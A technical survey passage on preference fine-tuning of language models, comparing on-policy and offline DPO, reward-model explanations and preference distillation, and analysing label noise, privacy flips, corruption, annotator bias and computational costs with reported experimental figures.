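Responses need not come from the latest policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied s, the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. At s = 1 the current policy generates every batch, while in offline training the initial model generates every response. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer, and separately on chat prompts, where a reward model picks the best and worst of several responses.

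| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| s = 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |

In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps (s = 100) worked as well as updating it every step (s = 1). On chat, s = 100 was unstable, and s = 10 came close to s = 1 on the measures in the table. With a second judge, the difference on Arena-Hard was larger, at 43.0% for s = 10 and 50.4% for s = 1. Intermediate schedules have the advantage that the generator can produce many batches in parallel while training continues. The choice of algorithm mattered less than the schedule. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for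 the same prompt, reached 58.1% on Math500 and 75.2% on AlpacaEval.

The experiment gives an on-policy learner more labels than a learner whose responses were all generated beforehand. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes. On each pass, the on-policy learner gets new responses with new scores, while the other learner sees the same pairs again. A program or reward model can supply these scores cheaply, but 47 human labels per prompt would be expensive. Fully on-policy training on chat prompts improved chat performance but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

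### Cases where fixed data do better

A weak model may learn more from other models' responses than from its own. Sun et al. trained five models with DPO, either on the responses in UltraFeedback or on fresh responses that the models themselves gave to the same prompts. The same preference model labelled both sets. The fresh responses required additional generation. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round.

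| Model | Before training | Fixed data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion parameters | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

Fresh data were better only for Llama-3, the strongest of the five models. For Zephyr, the better choice changed during training. After one round on fixed data, a second round on fresh data raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on fixed data. Training on fresh data first and fixed data second gave 22.2%, and two rounds on fresh data gave 19.2%.

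This order makes sense if a weak model seldom produces good responses. Its own pairs then compare one poor answer with another, whereas UltraFeedback includes answers from much better models. Sun et al. argue that variety matters most at this stage. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's on average but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 3.0 points with more UltraFeedback pairs, 8.6 with the Llama-3 pairs and 12.5 with Zephyr's own responses.

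To choose between the two sources, Sun et al. use the preference model to compare fresh responses with fixed ones, then train on the set that wins more often. This rule selected the better source in most of their DPO experiments. It failed for Zephyr after a round of fresh data, when it selected more fresh data although fixed data helped more. In the first round, it would also have wrongly selected the Llama-3 responses over UltraFeedback's, because it measures quality and ignores variety.

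Fixed responses can even come from weaker models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs from weak models. With preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored an average of 0.4 points higher than the official version, which was trained on Tülu 3's own preference data. Strong models had helped to produce that data, and its preferred responses were much better. The paper proposes that the model learns from the difference in quality within each pair, so the preferred response doesn't have to be better than what the model already writes. Consistent with this, preferred responses from a small Llama model improved accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 5.5 points, although that Llama model is worse at these problems than Tülu 3. Both the Qwen data and the official data were fixed before training,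 so the comparison doesn't test continually fresh data.

Mixing data sources is an inexpensive compromise between collecting fresh data and using only a fixed dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes adding one batch of the model's own responses, generated before training, to an existing dataset, which avoids repeated calls to annotators. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) draws responses with equal probability from a fixed dataset and from the initial model, and reports that combining them improves alignment. The paper calls the second source on-policy, but its responses all come from the model before preference training, so both sources are offline in the sense used here.

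Changing the loss can also close the gap. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found that on-policy versions of DPO and two other methods gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions. They then made two changes to the offline versions:

1. Every k steps, replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training.
2. Limit how far the probability ratio of each token can move before computing the loss.

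With the same fixed data, the modified methods matched on-policy training and ran up to six times as fast. On mathematics tasks, a modified GRPO could generate new training data up to 64 times less often with no loss of performance. The modified methods can match on-policy training with fixed data only if the initial model assigns a fairly high probability to the tokens in the dataset.

Liu and colleagues explain this through prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge the probabilities of gains and losses. They assume, without measuring it, that people misjudge language model outputs in the same way as monetary gambles. A simpler explanation is that on-policy training usually updates the reference policy too, so some of the apparent benefit of fresh data may come from the changing reference. Changing the reference also removes the fixed penalty around π₀ on which the near-linear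 bounds rely.

### Why fresh responses can help without new labels

Fresh responses without new labels add no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues derive this from the data processing inequality in information theory, because the responses a policy generates depend only on the policy and on chance. Any gain from fresh responses must therefore come from using the existing labels better.

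Swamy and colleagues' proposed explanation is that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one. DPO also learns a reward, but its implied reward is a sum over tokens. To assign the right probability to the next token, the policy has to account for everything that could follow it, so learning this reward already requires learning to plan. A separate reward model only has to give the finished response one score. Swamy and colleagues compare the difference to checking a route through a maze versus finding one. Checking only requires confirming that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right direction at every junction.

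In the main comparison of their summarization experiments, labels and gradient steps were equal, but generated responses and computation were not. Several results fit the explanation:

- Reward models with a separate output predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained as implied reward models, although both started from the same model and used the same labels. They were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.
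- The advantage of on-policy training stayed at about 10 to 12 points of win rate as the number of labels changed. Swamy and colleagues expect it to disappear with unlimited labels, which would determine the best policy directly.
- When they limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, on-policy training improved the win rate by only about one point.
- When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, on-policy training gave no improvement. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it.

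The last two results are the most direct tests, but other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer sensible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. With ROUGE-L, a reward model has no access to the human summary of a new post, so its judgements of fresh summaries are probably poor. Training on poor judgements would not help, regardless of whether judging is easier than writing.

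*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of the explanation. It proves that a policy's implied reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ even if the policy produces correct responses at most e^(ηδ) times as often as π₀ does. A policy can therefore learn to rank responses correctly through DPO without learning to generate correct ones. At η = 5 and δ = 1, the factor is 148, so if π₀ solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a policy that solves it once in seven million can still rank every answer correctly.

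The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly through its implied reward, but it generated no correct routes. A separate reward model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly.

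Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implied rewards to their reliance on surface cues. Raising the implied reward of a response means making its exact tokens more likely, which may not help a paraphrase and can even hurt it. A separate reward model uses an internal representation that is similar for the response and its paraphrase. In tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models ranked paraphrased and translated responses more accurately, while implied rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code.

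Under both accounts, on-policy training can still help, because a better reward model scores fresh responses more accurately, whether its advantage comes from simplicity or from less reliance on exact wording. The Hamiltonian result also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a model can rank responses accurately without writing good ones. But it does not show that DPO failed to reach its target policy, π*. With a fixed penalty, π* may almost never solve the problem either, because it raises the probability of a correct answer by at most a factor of e^(ηδ), where δ is the reward advantage of correct answers.

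### Distilling the preference model into an offline policy

If the separate preference model is what helps, an offline learner could use it without generating any responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, propose a method of this kind called DP3O:

1. Fit a preference model to the fixed dataset.
2. Use it to estimate, for each pair, the probability p that the response with the winning label really is the better one.
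3. Train the policy on the same pairs with the DPO loss, but replace the target probability of 1 for the winner with α + (1 − α)p.

At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. With a smaller α, the policy learns that some pairs are close. If the better response wins 73% of the time, a single label is wrong 27% of the time, but an accurate preference model gives a target near 73% regardless of which response won. Zhang and colleagues prove that targets equal to the true probabilities reduce the variance of the training loss. Estimated probabilities add their own error, so the method helps only if the preference model is accurate enough.

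They compared the method with iterative DPO on 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A larger reward model supplied the original labels and judged the results. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds, each with a third of the prompts, and used a preference model fitted to the original labels to judge eight new responses per prompt. The two methods therefore used the same original labels and the same total number of prompts, but differed in how many responses they generated and how long they trained.

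| Method | Average win rate | Reward gain | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | 0.16 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | 1.20 | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

In this experiment, DP3O closes half of the gap to iterative DPO in win rate and about a third of the gap in reward, while taking 42% less time. The abstract calls the two methods' performance "comparable". The rest of the gap presumably comes from the fresh responses themselves, or from choosing the best and worst of eight. On larger models, DP3O's gain over DPO was smaller, at 2.5 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral 7B and 1.1 points for Llama-3 8B.

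Two further tests suggest that the separate preference model matters. Soft targets from a DPO policy's implied reward worked less well than those from the separate model. And when Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implied reward could memorize them completely, while the separate model stayed at chance. A function class that can fit random labels generally needs more data to learn real ones. Relying on a fitted model also hurts iterative DPO. With 30% of the original labels reversed, its average win rate fell to 54.4%, below DP3O's 59.6%, because it treated the preference model's mistaken predictions as certain during training.

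### What changes when the labels are new

The information argument does not apply to an online learner that collects labels for its fresh responses, since each label is a new observation of what people prefer. Tang and colleagues' results indicate that such labels would be most useful on responses unlike the preference model's training data. Their fitted preference model became less accurate as the policy trained, because the policy's responses grew less like that data. An on-policy learner without new labels eventually optimizes for the model's errors. New labels on current responses correct those errors by providing the improved coverage that the online theorems describe.

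Swamy and colleagues' data suggest that the old labels can support much further training before this becomes necessary. In one experiment, GPT-4o labelled only summaries from the initial model. Training on new summaries from the initial model, judged by the fitted reward model, gave about the same win rate as training on GPT-4o's labels. When the reward model judged summaries from the DPO-trained policy instead, training on those judgments improved that policy further without new GPT-4o labels.

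An online learner can therefore gain by using a separate reward model to get more out of each label, which requires no new labels, and by collecting new labels where the old data are thin. Experiments in which an outside model scores every fresh response, such as those by Lanchantin et al. and Kim et al., combine the two, so their full advantage cannot be treated as a reduction in labels due to better coverage. The first round in the experiments by Sun et al. comes closer to a fair test, because the same source labeled both sets of responses. Its result depended on whether the model could already write responses worth comparing.

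## Noisy labels, wrong models and the cost of computation

New labels can correct the errors of an old preference model only if the new labels are right. The theorems usually assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward, that this reward lies in the learner's reward class, and that the learner can do the fitting and sampling the algorithm requires. When one of these assumptions fails, some bounds keep their rate but require more labels, while others stop improving at a fixed error.

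### Labels flipped for privacy

A preference label may reveal something private about the annotator. Local differential privacy protects annotators by flipping each label with probability q = 1/(1 + e^s) before the learner sees it. A smaller privacy parameter s makes flips more likely and so gives more privacy. The learner knows q but not which labels were flipped.

Maximum likelihood still works if it takes the flips into account. If each label is flipped with probability q, a response that wins with probability P before flipping wins in the released labels with probability q + (1 − 2q)P. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* proves that this ordinary likelihood is near-optimal, whereas earlier work had designed special losses for this setting. Flipping multiplies every difference in winning probability by 1 − 2q, so detecting a difference takes about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many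 labels. The paper finds this factor for private versions of both χPO offline and XPO online, whose sample complexity still scales as 1/ε².

The near-linear rate survives too. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, combine the corrected likelihood with pessimism and a fixed KL penalty. Their offline learner needs about

η · D*² · e^B · log N / ((1 − 2q)² · ε)

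labels, where D*² is the coverage of the target policy and B the reward range. Their lower bound has the same dependence on ε and, when s is at most 1, on privacy.

The online method uses optimism and has a proven regret bound of order η·d·e^(2B)·log(NT/δ)/(1 − 2q)², where d is a version of the eluder dimension for pairs. Setting q to zero gives logarithmic regret for ordinary preference labels, without greedy sampling's exponential dependence on η. The bonus, like KL-UCB's, is too hard to compute for large reward classes, so the experiments tested only the offline method.

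The test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 38,821 labelled pairs. The third and fourth columns of the table give values calculated from the formula, and the last column gives the measured win rates.

| Privacy parameter s | Chance of a flip | Labels needed per clean label | Clean labels worth 38,821 private ones | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 401 | 97 | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 16.7 | 2,330 | 55.4% |
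| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 | 22,500 | 60.7% |

The model before preference training scored 53.8%, and DPO on clean labels scored 70.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that flipped labels and pessimism explain the gap between their method and DPO. They didn't run their method on clean labels, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from privacy and how much from the difference between the two training methods.

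The factor of 1.7 also applies only to close comparisons. For a reward difference of 5, a direct calculation at s = 2 gives a factor of about 28. Before any labels are flipped, the worse response wins only 0.7% of such comparisons, so nearly all of its wins in the released labels are the result of flips.

### Corrupted labels and a permanent error

Random flips cancel out over many labels because the learner knows how often they occur. Deliberate tampering doesn't. In the corruption model of *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad source. The gap in the paper's main theorems is then at most a constant times

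(1/(1 − 2q)) · √(log|Π|/n) + α,

both offline and online. The constant contains the same coverage and reward-range factors as the bounds for χPO and XPO. More labels shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. Earlier work had √α in place of α, so 1% corruption now adds 0.01 instead of 0.1 before multiplying by the constant.

If the tampering happens after the privacy flips, the second term becomes α/(1 − 2q), because the learner scales up the labels to undo the flips, which also scales up the tampering.

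A KL penalty makes small amounts of corruption less harmful. The table uses the earlier example with two responses, a uniform π₀, η = 1 and a true advantage of 1, and assumes that every corrupted label favours the worse response. The last column shows how many clean labels, on pairs containing both responses, would give an average error equal to the permanent gap.

| Corrupted labels | Observed wins of the better response | Permanent regularized gap | Clean labels with the same error |
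|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72.4% | 0.00014 | 3,700 |
| 5% | 69.5% | 0.0033 | 150 |
| 10% | 65.8% | 0.013 | 39 |

The regularized gap is quadratic in the reward error, whether that error comes from chance or from tampering, so ten times as much corruption makes the gap about a hundred times as large. The worst-case loss in plain reward is proportional to the corruption rate α. A learner that picks the more frequent winner can lose up to 0.02 with 1% corruption and 0.22 with 10%.

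An appendix to *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* states near-linear versions of these bounds in which the corruption term, α², shrinks as 1/n. This conflicts with the paper's own lemma, in which corruption adds nα² to the total squared error and so adds a constant α² to the average. The example agrees with the lemma.

### Several imperfect annotators

Hiring more annotators reduces random noise, but not errors they share. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives labels from M sources on one pair in each of K rounds. An ideal annotator's preferences define the learner's goal, and each source's winning probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over all rounds.

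Their regret bound is of order √(K/M) + ω, which is optimal up to logarithmic and dimension-dependent factors. Regret here is the total shortfall in the probability of beating a fixed reference policy, without a KL penalty. Dividing by K gives an average shortfall per round of order 1/√(KM) + ω/K. Since KM is the number of labels, adding sources reduces the number of rounds needed but not the number of labels.

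If every source is off by a constant amount b, then ω = bK and the average shortfall stays near b. The proof of the lower bound uses two responses, one of which the ideal annotator prefers with probability 1/2 + b. Every source picks each response with probability 1/2, so no algorithm can identify the better one, however many labels or sources it has. With five sources, each off by five percentage points, the error from bias exceeds the error from noise after about 80 rounds.

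A learner that treats all sources as ideal can do much worse. Shi and colleagues embed a linear bandit with corrupted rewards, a known hard problem, in a preference problem. Their naive learner averages the labels in each round, fits them by least squares and explores optimistically. Its confidence intervals allow only for random noise. Bias in the labels shifts the fit, and the true preferences can fall outside the intervals. Because it explores optimistically, the learner may then favour the same wrong responses for many rounds. Averaging more sources narrows the intervals without removing the bias.

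The naive learner's regret is at least of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. With K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 10, an average deviation of 0.1 percentage points per round, this lower bound is 1,000 if all constants are 1. The better algorithm has a bound of 60. It gives less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about, where a few distorted labels can shift the fit most. It needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and its guarantee no longer holds if the true value is higher.

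### One biased annotator

Suppose that a single annotator judges answers by r + g, where r is the true reward and g is a bias, such as a liking for long answers. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with r + g as the reward instead of r. As the number of labels grows, the learner's policy approaches one proportional to π₀·exp(η(r + g)), so further labels only bring it closer to the annotator's biased preferences. If two answers are equally good and equally likely under π₀, but g is 0.5 higher for the longer one, the final policy chooses the longer one 62% of the time at η = 1 and 99.3% at η = 10.

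*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (Li, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) warns that online learning can amplify such errors, because the policy chooses which responses the annotator sees. But if the class contains r + g, online and offline learners with enough coverage have the same biased target, and the online learner may just reach it sooner. The greater danger is an annotator who errs mainly on unusual responses. A pessimistic offline learner avoids them, while an exploring online learner seeks them out and is rewarded for producing more.

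Their proposed remedy is to prepare for any ideal annotator whose winning probabilities are within ρ of the real annotator's on every pair. The learner minimizes the worst loss that any such annotator could cause. On a given pair, the log loss for one label exceeds the loss for the opposite label by exactly the reward difference that the policy implies. Shifting the winning probability by ρ therefore adds ρ times this difference, and the worst-case loss is

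ordinary loss + ρ · (average absolute difference in implied reward),

where the average is over pairs from the current policy. The added term discourages the policy from implying strong preferences that a slightly different annotator might reverse.

This approach limits the damage if the ideal annotator's preferences differ from the observed ones by at most ρ, which the learner has to choose, but it doesn't recover the ideal preferences. For policies that are linear in known features and choose among finitely many responses, Li and colleagues prove that about 1/ε² labels bring the squared gradient of a smoothed version of the objective below ε. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy barely improve the objective, but the policy may still be far from the best one.

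In the experiment with 12 candidate responses per prompt, robust training reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and raised the loss under the ideal annotator from 0.6923 to 0.6931. But 0.6931 is log 2, the loss π₀ would have without any training. The average absolute difference in log-ratios also fell from 0.49 to 0.0025, so the robust policy had probably learned almost nothing.

### When no candidate reward is correct

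Even with perfect labels, an error remains if the class lacks the true reward. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* notes that its proofs then give the same bounds plus an approximation error. For a near-linear bound, the gap is then at most A/n + m, where n is the number of labels, A collects the constants and m is the error of the best candidate. Reaching a target gap ε > m takes A/(ε − m) labels. The next table shows this number for A = 1.

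| Target ε | Labels if m = 0 | Labels if m = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.006 | 167 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 200 | no number is enough |

The rate still looks near-linear well above m, but close to m the bound requires far more labels for each small improvement, and below m it gives no guarantee. A larger class reduces m but increases A.

The permanent error also depends on which pairs the annotators label, because maximum likelihood finds the candidate that best predicts those pairs, as in the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues. Online data can therefore help a misspecified learner by focusing the fit on responses the policy produces, but the near-linear theorems for realizable classes don't establish this.

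### Labels requested and responses generated

Most of the theorems assume exact fitting and exact sampling. Errors in either have a similar effect to misspecification, so a learner benefits from a 1/ε rate only if the loss from these errors is also below ε.

Exact sampling can take a lot of computation even when the reward is known. Rejection sampling from π₀ needs, on average, about as many draws per accepted response as the largest ratio π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x), which is 957 in the earlier example with responses A and B at η = 10.

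In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) therefore count feedback and generated responses separately. They study linear softmax policies and numerical rewards, and say that their algorithms extend to preferences. In their setting, the learner can find responses only by sampling from a policy.

Let C be the largest ratio π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x). For rewards between 0 and 1 and at least η³ features, any learner provably must either request feedback on a constant fraction of all possible responses or generate at least order min(C, e^(η/2)) responses. In the proof, the learner must find one good response that π₀ rarely produces. Other policies also rarely produce it unless their parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. The learner can search through exponentially many directions or keep sampling from π₀ until the response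 appears. Poor coverage therefore requires the learner to generate many responses, but the theorem doesn't imply that it requires many labels.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the two costs apart:

1. Draw many pairs from π₀ for each prompt, and request feedback only on pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier feedback hardly covers.
2. Fit a reward to all the feedback so far.
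3. For a new prompt, draw one response from π₀ and use rejection sampling to draw another from the policy for the fitted reward, ignoring the reward estimate where the feedback from step 1 leaves it uncertain.
4. Request feedback on both responses, and repeat from step 2.

With d features and ε below 1/η, the algorithm needs about ηd²R_max²/ε feedback queries, which is near-linear in 1/ε and includes no coverage coefficient. It must also generate on the order of C·η²·R_max² times the square of that many responses. For d = 10, η = 10, R_max = 1, C = 957 and ε = 0.01, this means 100,000 queries and about 10¹⁵ generated responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could generate fewer responses. The final policy also requires heavy computation to use, since each answer can take on the order of C draws from π₀.

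Changing the training loss can't achieve the same combination, because methods such as online DPO and XPO still explore only with policies from the class. Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can keep both feedback and computation polynomial in the relevant quantities, even if computation is allowed to grow with e^η. The proof assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time, and encodes such a problem in the features so that finding a useful exploratory policy would solve it. So although XPO needs few labels, there is no efficient way to minimize its loss in the worst case if the conjecture holds. Gradient training may still work on ordinary problems.

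Generating text in steps can reduce the computation needed. If the optimal policy is itself a linear softmax over the next token, a second algorithm's computation depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token instead of a whole response. If the ratio is 2 for each of 100 tokens, the ratio for the full response can be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. This algorithm's other requirements are polynomial but much higher than SpannerSampling's.

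### A bound that includes training a neural network

*On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the gradient steps instead of assuming an exact minimizer. The reward model and policy can both be neural networks. The learner trains the reward model to predict preferences between responses from the policy that is optimal for that same reward model, so each change to the reward model also changes the data.

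They obtain a sample complexity of order ε^(−7/2). At ε = 0.01 this is 10 million, a thousand times 1/ε². Their policy objective has no KL penalty, so the proof can't use the curvature that gives the near-linear rates. They also measure error on their joint training problem instead of the regularized gap. The difference between the exponents is therefore not due only to optimization.

Their result still relies on weak gradient domination, which roughly means that the gradient can be small only where the objective is nearly optimal, so there are no bad points where training could get stuck. Without this assumption, a proof about gradient steps usually guarantees only a small gradient, as in the theorem by Li and colleagues.
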